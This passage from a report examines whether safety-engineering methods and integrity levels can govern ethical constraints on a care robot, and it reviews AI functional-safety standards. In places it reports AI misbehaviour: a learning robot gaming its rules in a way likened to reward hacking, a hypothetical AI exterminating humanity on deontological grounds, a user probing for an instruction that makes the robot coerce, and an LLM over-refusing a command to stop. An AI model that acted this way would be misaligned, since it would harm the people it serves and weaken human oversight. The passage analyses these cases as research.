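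Porter and colleagues also list three early signs that would suggest their template works: teams can complete it, it brings up problems that other methods miss, and it leads to changes that make the system's effects fairer. Because a misleading case could show all three signs, researchers could test more directly whether reviewers would notice one by planting faults in sample cases, such as a missing row for cyclists, and counting how many faults the reviewers catch.

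A low score would be a good reason not to treat a finished ethics case as proof, but a weaker reason to stop asking for one. Without an ethics case, people could overlook the 20 extra injuries to cyclists because the total had fallen by 150.

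## The case that ethics is more than avoiding hazards

Ethical governors and BS 8611 start from a list of things that might go wrong, and ethics cases mostly do too. Engineers then prevent each one, make it rarer, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some philosophers and logicians think this method misses much of ethics even when engineers carry it out perfectly.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that ethics deals with values, rights, freedoms and rival ideas of a good life, and that "only the most reductionist account of morality would equate it with preventing harm". They were criticising people who try to build moral machines, but their objection also applies to anyone who treats ethical problems as hazards. How serious the objection is depends on what a hazard analysis leaves out.

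### When no state is safe

A safety function needs a safe state to move to. The pressure trip shuts a valve, and an ignition lock keeps a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a couple drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car to escape, but the lock detects alcohol on her breath and the car won't start. The lock has worked as specified, but the state its designers chose as safe has left her with her attacker, though letting her drive could also have killed someone.

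The care robot faces a slower version of this problem. If it drops the subject when a user with heart disease refuses a tablet, the user remains in danger, but by the third day of refusals a tired person may feel bullied by another explanation. The robot could tell the user's daughter, who might well persuade the user to take the tablet, but that would break a confidence. Switching itself off would leave the user in the same danger as dropping the subject. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan) uses the same case to show that a robot built only for safety might try to make sure the patient always takes the medicine, and so ignore the patient's right to refuse.

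Engineers can reply that they have met this problem before. For example, shutting down an aircraft's engines in mid-air doesn't make it safe. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article for the factory automation trade, warns that stopping a robot partway through an action can create risks of its own. The article recommends that engineers approve in advance how the robot will exit each action, then withdraw its authorization at random moments and compare what it does with the plan.

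The care robot's team could borrow this test. They might agree with the user and a doctor that after a refusal the robot explains the risk once, leaves the tablet on the table, and asks whether it may call the pharmacist. Testers could then say no at random points in the conversation. There is usually also time to bring in a human, because a missed dose seldom causes harm within seconds. Formosa and Ryan point out that a self-driving car about to crash can't do this.

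So the robot can have an agreed exit, and engineers can verify that the robot takes it. But harm can still follow, so this exit is not a safe state in the standard's sense. A few people judged it the least bad option for one user, and no test of the robot can show that they were right. The user's heart may also get worse, or the user may change their mind.

The dilemma arises mostly because the robot has to help the user stay well, as well as obey bans on deception, coercion and secret monitoring. If it only had to obey the bans, holding back would nearly always be a safe state, although silence can mislead, for instance when the user asks whether the daughter knows.

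### Duties to help

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, with each contributor writing separately. In it, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who built the GenEth system, say that ethics means taking the best action in a situation as well as preventing harm. The best action may do some harm. For example, a robot minding a small child might be right to push her over to keep her from running in front of a car. Formosa and Ryan add that a robot can be perfectly safe, in that it will never knock you into a river, and still not try to save you when you fall in.

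A safety engineer would say that failing to act is a failure like any other, as when an airbag doesn't inflate. Teams use the guidewords "none" in HAZOP and "never" in EHAZOP to look for such omissions. A team could record the hazard "never calls for help after a fall" and specify an alarm that would make a good safety function: if the user lies on the floor without moving for 60 seconds, the robot must call for help within the next 10.

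This works for rescues, where a definite event triggers the duty, but less well for other kinds of help. HAZOP identifies departures from what the designers intended, so a robot can fail by omission only if somebody has already given it the task. A robot sold as a medicine reminder doesn't fail by this standard when it ignores a user's loneliness, even if it could easily suggest a phone call. Poulsen thinks a care robot that can't recognise a need for company lets something the user values suffer. In an earlier study with 102 participants, Poulsen found that people considered a robot that adapts to each user's values acceptable and usable. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such a robot would make anyone less lonely.

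Helping also has no natural stopping point, whereas an engineer can stop reducing a risk once it is as low as reasonably practicable. After the phone call, the robot could suggest a walk, then a lunch club, then a letter to an old friend, and at some point the help turns into nagging. Philosophers call helping others an imperfect duty, because everyone ought to do it but has some latitude about whom to help, when and how much. A team can't count the times the robot wasn't kind enough in the way it can count the falls after which the robot raised no alarm.

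Makers can still pursue kindness as an ordinary design goal, as they pursue comfort in a car. They would need evidence other than the reliability of a safety function to show that a system is kind.

### Wrongs that hurt nobody

Suppose the robot's maker secretly records the user at home. Nobody watches the recordings, no hacker steals them, and the software deletes them after a year. The user never finds out and suffers no injury, distress or loss. Most people would still say the maker wronged the user.

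If risk is severity multiplied by probability, this recording poses no risk, because its severity is zero. The risk matrix has no suitable category for it either. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) reproduces a version from IEC 61508 whose mildest severity column, "negligible", means minor injuries at worst. In that column, even the most frequent hazards are rated only "undesirable", and those in the next frequency band down are "tolerable".

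Factory engineers recognise something similar. Gill-Lakhowal notes that a safe action can still be unauthorised. A robot arm shouldn't finish a movement after the operator has withdrawn permission, even if finishing it would endanger nobody.

The obvious remedy is to define harm more widely. BS 8611 includes psychological harm, but a user who never learns of the recording suffers none, so a team would have to count the violation of privacy as a harm in itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that once harm includes the misuse of personal data, every phone, fridge and kettle on a home network can do harm. Anyone who thinks that a machine capable of harm needs moral reasoning would then have to give it to all of these devices. This is a good argument against that belief, but not against a wide definition of harm, because a manufacturer can prevent the harm without moral reasoning, for example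 by leaving the microphone out of a kettle.

Under the wider definition, secret recording is listed as a hazard that somebody has to deal with, but the decision then depends on how the team scores it. Suppose cameras in 10,000 homes would prevent 15 serious falls a year, but only if they are secret, because users who know about a camera switch it off. The team scores a serious fall at 1,000 points of harm and a year of secret recording in one home at 1. Recording everyone then adds 10,000 points and removes 15,000, so total harm falls. If the team scores the recording at 2 instead, recording everyone adds 20,000 points and total harm rises.

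Nobody has evidence that the score should be 1 rather than 2. Enough prevented falls would outweigh any finite score, and many people think a right protects someone from exactly this kind of calculation. An infinite score would be no better, because even a tiny chance of the camera coming on by accident would then outweigh any benefit, and the robot could never have a camera.

It seems better to state a right such as privacy as a fixed requirement than to weigh it in the risk assessment. For example, a camera must not receive power unless a light visible to the user is on. Engineers can build that about as easily as the switch that stops a blade when someone lifts the cover. They would have to admit, however, that someone added the requirement for a moral reason and that it didn't come from the risk assessment.

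### Disagreement about what counts as a hazard

Everyone designing protection for a tank already agrees that it shouldn't burst. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a case where a design team might disagree about what to prevent, in which an older person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot brings it, it may be contributing to poor health or simply doing what its user asked. One member of a hazard analysis team might record "fetches the wine" as a hazard and another "refuses to fetch the wine", and protecting the user against either would guarantee the other.

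According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens concludes that programming ethics into machines is moot because people will never agree on an ethical theory. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on a good deal without a shared theory. They point to the broad consensus on the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics, and note that people make moral decisions every day despite their disagreements. In their view, disagreement makes moral machines harder to build but doesn't show that nobody should build them.

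There is a little evidence on how far people agree. The Andersons asked five ethicists whether they would have made the same choices as GenEth in several kinds of dilemma. Agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent, according to Winfield and colleagues. It was lowest on whether a carer should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind, which is almost exactly the care robot's problem. Five professional ethicists are a small and unusual group, and nurses, patients and their families may well agree less.

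Supporters of ethical constraints can add that safety engineering has always involved value judgements. Engineers weigh lives against money when they judge whether the cost of a safety measure is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, and their choice between two car designs can move risk from passengers to cyclists. So contested values alone are not a reason to dismiss an ethical constraint.

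The two disagreements still differ, because people who argue about the tank disagree about how much to spend on preventing an event none of them wants, while people who argue about the wine disagree about whether there is anything to prevent. Better accident data would help settle the argument about the tank, but better data on wine and health might not bring people any closer to agreeing about the wine.

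One response is to build the disagreement into the machine. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, pairs a system that learns from rewards with a separate adviser. The adviser represents several stakeholders, who may disagree, and their reasons for applying a norm or making an exception. A reasoning program then works out which norms apply in the situation. This makes the system more transparent, since a user could in principle find out that the manufacturer's argument had prevailed over theirs. But people have to write the norms and reasons by hand or let an algorithm extract them from data, which moves the moral choices to an earlier stage.

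Bans on deception, coercion and secret monitoring are less contested than the wine example, but people still disagree about how they apply in some cases. A widow with dementia may ask every morning where her husband is. Some carers think the kind answer is that he's at work, and others would never say that.

### What to do after breaking a rule

Suppose the robot has already told the user that the tablet is a vitamin. The rule "never deceive the user" doesn't cover what to do next, but the robot ought to correct the lie before the next dose. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only because someone has broken another. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full. If the cabinet isn't full, the agent ought to place an order next.

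Lopez-Miguel tries to bring such cases into safety engineering by putting a price on the breach. A self-driving car meets a red light and can stop or drive through. Its journey is worth 1 divided by the number of minutes it takes. A crash carries a penalty, M, which expresses how averse to risk the car should be. Leaving out some very small terms, the car stops if

M × (probability of a crash) > (value of the journey without the wait) − (value with the wait).

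In the worked example, the journey takes 50 minutes and the light stays red for one minute. The loss from waiting is therefore 1/50 − 1/51, or about 0.00039. Lopez-Miguel takes a crash probability of 5 in a million, from the risk matrix's "remote" band, and finds that M must exceed 78.4. The numbers are only illustrative, and Lopez-Miguel leaves applying the method to real data for future work.

This shows how an engineer could turn a tolerable risk into a setting in the car, but the setting depends heavily on how the formula treats time. On a 10-minute journey, the same one-minute wait has a penalty of about 0.009. With M still at 78.4, the car would drive through at any crash probability below roughly 1 in 8,600, which is 23 times the threshold for the longer trip. A different formula for time could fix that.

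A deeper problem is that the car gives no weight to the red light itself. On an empty road with good visibility, it would drive through every time. Lopez-Miguel recognises that this works only while most other drivers obey the signals. If every car worked this way, crashes at junctions would become more likely, and cars might end up running red lights and stopping at green ones.

The method also sets a penalty for a breach before it happens, but doesn't cover what the car should do afterwards. Researchers in logic have done more on this. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* why ordinary methods struggle with duties that arise after a breach. Many safe-learning systems use linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "always keep 10 metres from the car behind". This logic can't express a duty that depends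 on the breach of another. Once the gap falls below 10 metres, the condition is false whatever the car does next, so it can't be used to tell a good next move from a bad one.

Neufeld and colleagues instead used a logic of obligations and permissions. They put it in a separate supervisor for a program that had learned to play Pac-Man, and gave the supervisor rules such as a "vegan" ban on eating ghosts. The supervisor changes a move only if it would break a rule. If every move would break a rule, the supervisor picks the least bad move and records the violation.

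Later work by the same group ranks the rules. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a program that has to avoid dangerous areas on a grid and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. The program crosses a dangerous area once because it would otherwise be stuck at the start. Later it takes the permitted route, even though it could collect more resources by crossing another dangerous area. It still follows the rule after breaking it once, as a decent person would after breaking a promise.

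Safety engineers also plan for failed protection. If the trip on the tank fails, the relief valve opens. A care robot could likewise have a second layer that reviews each day's conversations and corrects any false statement before the next dose. Both layers can limit damage, but high pressure opens the relief valve even if nothing has detected that the trip failed, whereas the robot can't correct a lie until something detects it. Correcting a lie also does more than limit damage, because a user who took the tablet and came to no harm is still owed the truth.

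Learning systems may also find ways around such rules. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. A robot that must stop after a refusal might learn to leave the room before the user can answer. The AIhub article describes a related fault in systems that earn a reward whenever they satisfy the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop". The rule is also satisfied when there are no pedestrians, so the system may learn to linger on empty roads. The group's remedy was to punish violations instead of rewarding compliance.

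### Safe AI and moral AI

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that safety and morality are separate targets for AI. D'Alessandro calls an AI safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and morally aligned if it can judge almost any action by a set of rules that largely guide what it does and have a good claim to be called moral.

An AI can be safe without being ethical, and the reverse is also possible. D'Alessandro imagines a dishonest, abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers, who know not to take it seriously. The chatbot is safe, but its behaviour is morally unacceptable. Conversely, an AI that sought the greatest total good might sacrifice many human test subjects to achieve it.

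Duty-based ethics, or deontology, looks safer because it usually forbids harming people. D'Alessandro thinks this is misleading when the AI is very capable. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for giving an equal benefit. Some philosophers have used this idea to argue against having children:

1. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures.
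2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Creating a person is therefore wrong.

An AI that accepted this might expect humans to use it to create vast future populations, perhaps by settling other galaxies. To avoid taking part in such a great wrong, it might get rid of the roughly ten billion people who could make it take part. A human who reached that conclusion would probably decide that the theory was mistaken. D'Alessandro worries that nobody can count on an AI to do the same.

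D'Alessandro would put safety before morality where they conflict, for four reasons. First, people can usually lift a safety restriction later, but they can't undo extinction. Second, what is morally best may not be best all things considered. Third, there may be no objective moral truths, whereas people certainly have an interest in surviving. Fourth, an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams is that humans may owe their own species loyalty even against a wiser and fairer judge. The first reason is the most persuasive because it needs no particular moral theory, only some doubt about whether the AI's morals are correct. The others rest on philosophical claims that many people reject.

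This priority applies only when the risk of catastrophic harm is great enough, so it doesn't show that a patient's health outranks the patient's refusal. Poulsen defends a broader version, in which physical safety always overrides a robot's ethical decisions. In Poulsen's example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if the user is about to hit something. This makes sense for a wheelchair, which might injure a bystander. But the same ordering would have the robot override the user who refuses the tablet, which is the mistake Formosa and Ryan warned about.

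D'Alessandro explains why it is hard to combine both kinds of AI by giving a system moral rules and adding absolute bans on harm, much as a governor adds a veto. Almost every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so banning every action with such a chance would stop the AI from doing almost anything. Banning only actions whose probability of serious harm exceeds some threshold would let it act, but the threshold would be arbitrary. Such a ban also wouldn't rank forbidden actions, which would matter a great deal if the AI had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

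The arbitrary threshold would trouble a safety engineer less than a philosopher, because a limit of one burst tank in 1,000 years is also somewhat arbitrary and is still useful. The ranking problem is more serious, because a governor for a capable AI might have to compare thousands of bad options. A pressure trip never has to rank anything because it can do only one thing. The supervisor for Pac-Man can choose a lesser evil, but it has only a few moves to compare.

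In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) rejects safety as the overriding aim for a different reason. If some AI systems were persons, designing them to subordinate themselves to human interests would be like creating a race of slaves, even if they served with pleasure. A constraint could then work perfectly and still wrong the machine. This argument doesn't apply to robots that aren't persons, which presumably include the medicine reminder. But a team that looked only for harm to humans would miss this kind of wrong in its hazard analysis.

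### Whether to build moral machines at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ethics is more than safety, and they conclude that engineers should build safe machines and leave the ethics to people. Engineers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors without giving either machine moral reasoning. A machine can also do valuable work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Corti, for instance, is an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do.

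They also worry that the word "moral" will lead users to believe that a robot cares about them. They want people to call such machines "safe robots", and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly can reason ethically. Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants robots to remain tools that serve humans, and Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller want responsibility to stay with humans.

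Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral machines a false one. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but think a machine may need to make moral judgements where doing nothing allows harm, where one person's safety conflicts with another's, or where safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. Even then, it needs to do so only if leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, considers programming machines to freeze whenever they face a moral choice, but objects that such machines would no longer be autonomous and few people would want them. Winfield, who has his own doubts about ethical robots, agreed in the same paper that ethical robots are not inevitable, but thought the call for a moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop them commercially.

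Critics have also dismissed the existing ethical robots as "safety plus", meaning machines that are only a bit safer than usual. Winfield and colleagues reply that a good intention makes an act ethical, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This standard is too broad, because the designer of a lift door also intends to protect people, which would make the door ethical too.

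The case against moral machines doesn't rule out all ethical safety functions. A light wired to a camera and a fixed limit on reminders require no moral reasoning by the robot, because the designers have done it in advance. Formosa and Ryan put such devices in the same class as a cash machine, which pays out the right amount without representing honesty. The moratorium wouldn't apply to them, but it might well cover Winfield's consequence engine, or a monitor that had to judge whether a sentence would mislead a particular listener.

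Supporters of ethical constraints can also say that they only ever promised a minimum. A fire code doesn't make a house a good home, but that is no objection to the code. If the constraints are only a minimum, most of the arguments above don't count against the bans on deception, coercion and secret monitoring. The bans don't have to cover every duty to help, and the system again has a safe state.

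It does so by not claiming to cover all of ethics, which should affect what a manufacturer may say. A robot could pass every test for the three bans and still ignore a lonely user all day. Its maker could truthfully advertise that the camera never runs without a light and that the robot stops after two reminders. But a family would reasonably expect much more from a robot labelled "certified ethical".

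## Can an ethical constraint be given an integrity level?

If a care robot is designed never to coerce its user, the user's family will want to know how often it fails to comply. For a pressure trip, engineers answer that question with a safety integrity level (SIL). To assign and justify a SIL, they need a failure they can count, a judgement of how severe the harm is, an estimate of how often the function has to act, and evidence that it fails rarely enough. All four are difficult to obtain for a rule that the robot must not coerce someone who refuses to take a tablet.

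### Counting acts of coercion

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls a subject precise to the extent that questions about it have definite real-world answers, and vague to the extent that they don't. Whether a brake stops a blade within one second of someone lifting its cover is a precise question, because two inspectors with stopwatches will agree on the answer. Whether the robot coerced someone is a vague one, and two nurses listening to the same recording may disagree. Software can still be accurate about a vague subject. Whether a medical scan looks normal is a vague question, but doctors can compare the software's answers with expert opinion and with what later happens to the patients.

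Experts can judge whether a user was coerced, but there is very little later evidence to check their judgement against. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, whereas later events are unlikely to show whether a user who gave in was worn down or simply changed their mind. The user's own account helps, although people who give in under pressure sometimes describe it afterwards as their own decision.

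The usual remedy is to count something easier. The team could define failure as giving more than two reminders after a refusal, which anyone can check from a log. But the robot could keep to two reminders and still coerce the user, for instance by saying that their daughter will be very upset.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers study 10,000 refusals and find that the robot coerced the user in 40 of them. In 30 of those cases it did so by giving a third reminder, and in the other 10 it used some other kind of pressure. A separate function that blocks third reminders would then have these results:

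| How often the blocking function fails | Coercive conversations left |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 (the weakest SIL 1) | 13 |
| 1 time in 100 | 10.3 |
| 1 time in 10,000 (the weakest SIL 4) | 10.003 |
| Never | 10 |

Going from SIL 1 to SIL 4 would take enormous effort and prevent three coercive conversations. A rule that also covered remarks about the daughter might prevent several more, even if the robot followed it rather unreliably. A SIL measures how well a function does its specified job, and here most of the remaining harm lies outside the specification.

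### Severity and demand

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report uses IEC 61508's definition of harm, so coercion has no severity unless it makes someone ill.

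In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025), a safety researcher at York, leaves open whether discrimination, privacy violations and other moral harms belong to AI safety or to AI ethics. Either way, Habli argues, developers should consider these harms systematically and include them in safety work where they are causally relevant. One of Habli's examples is a safety measure that unjustly limits someone's freedom. A robot that bullies people into taking their medicine fits that description.

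If the team accepts coercion as a harm, it can split the rule into several hazards, just as it would separate a leak from an explosion. A third reminder is a nuisance, but a robot that blocks the doorway confines someone. The team can easily rank these two, but to set a SIL it has to place them on a scale designed for injuries, and nobody has a good way to decide whether ten minutes behind a blocked door is worse than a broken wrist.

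The rate of demand varies greatly between users, though it looks simpler because each refusal is one demand on the function. On the hourly scale, a function that just meets SIL 1 may fail about 0.088 times a year in each home. That is one failure in about 1,200 refusals for someone who refuses twice a week, and one in about 42,000 for someone with dementia who refuses ten times a day. To meet the same SIL, the robot in the second home therefore needs a failure rate per refusal 35 times lower.

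The robot also influences the rate of refusals. More reminders produce more refusals, and a user who learns that "no" starts an argument may stop saying it. The log would then show fewer refusals and failures, as if the robot had improved. Unlike a drop in pressure surges at the tank, which is good news, a drop in refusals at home could be a sign that coercion is working.

### How many trials it takes

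Suppose the team settles for the two-reminder rule and wants to show by testing that the robot keeps it. If the robot fails with probability *p* at each refusal, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p* once that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Applied to the scale for functions that act only when needed, the formula gives these numbers:

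| To enter | Failure rate must be below | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p* trials, or about 475 for SIL 2. In practice, the team would probably fix the fault, which changes the software, and so restart the count.

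Ten volunteers who each refuse 30 times could complete the trials for SIL 2 in a day or two. At five minutes each, the trials for SIL 4 would take 2,500 hours of acting, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a product that will enter thousands of homes.

A robot that hears two refusals a week belongs on the stricter hourly scale. SIL 1 then allows one failure in 1,200 refusals, which takes about 3,600 trials to demonstrate, and SIL 2 takes about 36,000. Braband and Schäbe count hours instead of trials. They give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and add that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. Their SIL 1 figure is for the strict end of the band, and the same formula gives 300,000 hours for the lenient end.

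A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would accumulate 300 million hours in about four months. But the maker would have to put the robots into people's homes before it had the evidence and leave the software unchanged the whole time.

### When the arithmetic stops working

The formula assumes that each trial is a fair and independent sample of the refusals that the robot will meet in use. Repeated trials with the same people don't meet this assumption. Suppose one user in 100 speaks in a way that the robot always misunderstands, perhaps because of a stroke. A test with 30 randomly chosen users has a 74 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, however many times each person refuses.

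The team could run 30,000 trials overnight by having another AI system play the users. Those trials would show how the robot responds to the simulator's refusals, which might be clearer and more polite than those of real users. Simulated users can help find faults quickly, but they give little support for an estimate of the failure rate until someone has compared them with real users.

Some people will also look for failures on purpose. If a father refuses his tablets, his son might try different instructions until one makes the robot keep pressing him to take them. If one instruction in 10,000 works, random testing could suggest that the robot is close to SIL 4. But once the son finds an instruction that works, he can use it every morning.

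The robot may change too. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines verification, because the system's behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. It adds that reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones. Its scheme therefore allows learning during use only where the AI has no effect on a safety function. The part of the robot that recognises refusals would not be allowed to adapt to its user, although a robot that knew how a particular person says no might well coerce that person less.

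Finally, the formula assumes that somebody can tell whether each trial was a failure. If the reviewers overlook half of all coercive conversations, finding none in 3,000 supports an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate, rather than 1 in 1,000. If they instead wrongly object to one harmless conversation in 100, they would report about 30 failures in 3,000 trials of even a perfect robot. These error rates are optimistic, given that five ethicists agreed with the GenEth system only 75 per cent of the time on when to accept a patient's decision.

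The standards don't rely on testing to give software a SIL. The introduction to the draft third edition of IEC 61508, which the IEC circulated for a vote in 2025, says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer may still claim the target failure rate after meeting all the standard's requirements for careful development. The draft also distinguishes more clearly than the second edition between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved, a grade for their precautions against built-in faults.

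An ethical constraint could in principle get its integrity level in the same way. The team would write the reminder counter with the techniques the standard recommends for SIL 2 and claim SIL 2. But these techniques show that a program matches its specification, so they would work for "no more than two reminders" but not for "don't coerce" until somebody has turned that into a specification. TR 5469's list of problems with verifying AI begins with the "non-existence of an a priori specification".

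### What the safety standards permit AI to do

The software part of the 2010 standard has one short entry on AI, in a table that marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, think the drafters had in mind a control system that uses AI to repair itself after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. On their reading, the entry doesn't cover AI that engineers have built into the controller from the start.

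TR 5469 replaces this single entry with three classes of AI technology, based on how far engineers can check it:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- **Class III:** existing standards aren't enough, and nobody knows which extra methods would be.

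One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary program libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is "more likely" class II or III.

The drafters also sort AI into four levels by how it is used. At level A it is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it. Any class of AI is acceptable at level D, because conventional engineering provides the protection. The drafters knew of no adequate method for class III AI at any other level.

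Suppose the care robot uses a learned model to talk to the user and a simple counter to block the third reminder. The model is at level C, even though the counter provides the protection. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety function has to act, and the model does this by deciding when to mention tablets. To reach level D, the designers would probably have to let an ordinary timer decide when reminders begin, as well as keeping the counter separate from the model.

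TR 5469 is only guidance, but the third edition of IEC 61508 will give its classes formal weight. The draft of Part 1 from BSI applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware running such software. Part 3 covers software. In the draft on BSI's website, the phrase about classes II and III has no verb, so readers can't tell whether the standard applies to them.

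The IEC's final vote on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. The public summary of the final text mentions a clarification on AI but doesn't give the wording on class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a web page from an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TS 22440 is also unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI, and for AI tools that help develop either. BSI's proposal applies to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning. Part 3, which gives examples and is listed under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until TS 22440 is ready, the new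 standard has a class for a developer's class II software, but the developer lacks the requirements for that class.

### An error budget for hearing "no"

Braband and Schäbe count an AI system's mistakes toward the same limit as random hardware failures. In their example for SIL 1, they allocate half of the permitted failure probability, 0.05, to the hardware and the other half to an AI system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Half of the AI's share, 0.025, is for dangerous sorting errors, and the rest covers the chance that the engineers misjudged the averages or spreads used in their calculation.

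To try their method on refusals, suppose the robot scores each reply for how much it sounds like a refusal. In this invented case, refusals average 7 and other replies average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. To miss no more than 2.5 per cent of refusals, the robot has to treat every score above about 4.1 as a refusal. It will then also drop the subject after about 8 per cent of other replies, and some of those users may forget their medicine.

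At SIL 4, by the same division, the robot may miss only 0.0025 per cent of refusals. The cut-off falls to about 0.9, so the robot drops the subject after about 76 per cent of replies that weren't refusals. It would coerce almost nobody but be useless as a reminder. A better model would separate the two kinds of reply more widely, but with any given model, a stricter limit on coercion leads to more missed medicine.

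The calculation also depends heavily on the bell curve, because the SIL 4 cut-off lies four standard deviations from the average refusal, where the team would have almost no data. Braband and Schäbe call their own example academic and say that engineers would have to justify such assumptions in practice. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is still controversial.

Because of these difficulties, Braband and Schäbe see two simpler options, which are to use AI only where its mistakes have no critical consequences or to have a simpler system with the necessary SIL check every dangerous decision. The second option raises the question of how independent the checker can be. They also think an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. This exemption fits coercion poorly, because a user who is giving in to pressure is also less likely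 to switch the robot off.

### Where large language models fall

No standards body appears to have assigned large language models (LLMs) to a class by name. LLMs are deep-learning models, so the remark in TR 5469 would make class II or III more likely. The choice between the two probably depends on what the model is used for.

Habli writes that developers of general-purpose models aim for broad applicability and often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, which leaves a gap between what people hope the AI will do and any concrete specification that engineers could test. Habli considers hazard-based risk analysis feasible though challenging for AI with one narrow job. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, and the company that puts the model into a product often can't see enough of the model or its training data to estimate how likely harm is.

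On this reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot that is supposed to avoid coercing people belongs in class III, because nobody can list the properties to check. A small language model that never changes after training and only labels replies as refusals or not might qualify for class II. That is an inference from the definitions, and an assessor could reasonably disagree.

Ladkin's main criticism of TR 5469 points to the same distinction. The report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it. Ladkin objects that this doesn't describe adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to steer the machine. NASA tested such a system in a modified F-15 fighter, aiming to let the pilot fly normally after damage to some control surfaces. The network's output went into the commands that moved the aircraft. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 leaves adaptive controllers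 without an adequate safety standard.

Ladkin's paper doesn't cover LLMs, but the care robot could follow either design. If a model only classifies whether a response is a refusal and ordinary code does the rest, the robot matches the design the drafters envisaged. If the model also determines what the robot says next, it is more like the network in the F-15, and checking only how it classifies refusals would not be enough.

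The car industry has gone further than most by including human values in a safety document. ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, defines value alignment as system behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent". Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found that the document gives the subject only a few short sections. It suggests five methods: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, reward modelling and robustness testing. Feakins and colleagues class only the last two as quantitative. For an LLM, they interpret the specification of values as written instructions to the model, an approach that other researchers have compared to "a fox guarding the henhouse".

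Feakins and colleagues also ran an experiment with Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the car. They gave four LLMs the same 30 commands, set on a highway, at an intersection and in a car park. One model refused an instruction to stop. They connect this with over-refusal, a side effect of alignment in which a model declines harmless requests. Training meant to prevent harm may therefore have disabled a basic safety function. Some models also took many seconds to answer, which is far too long for steering.

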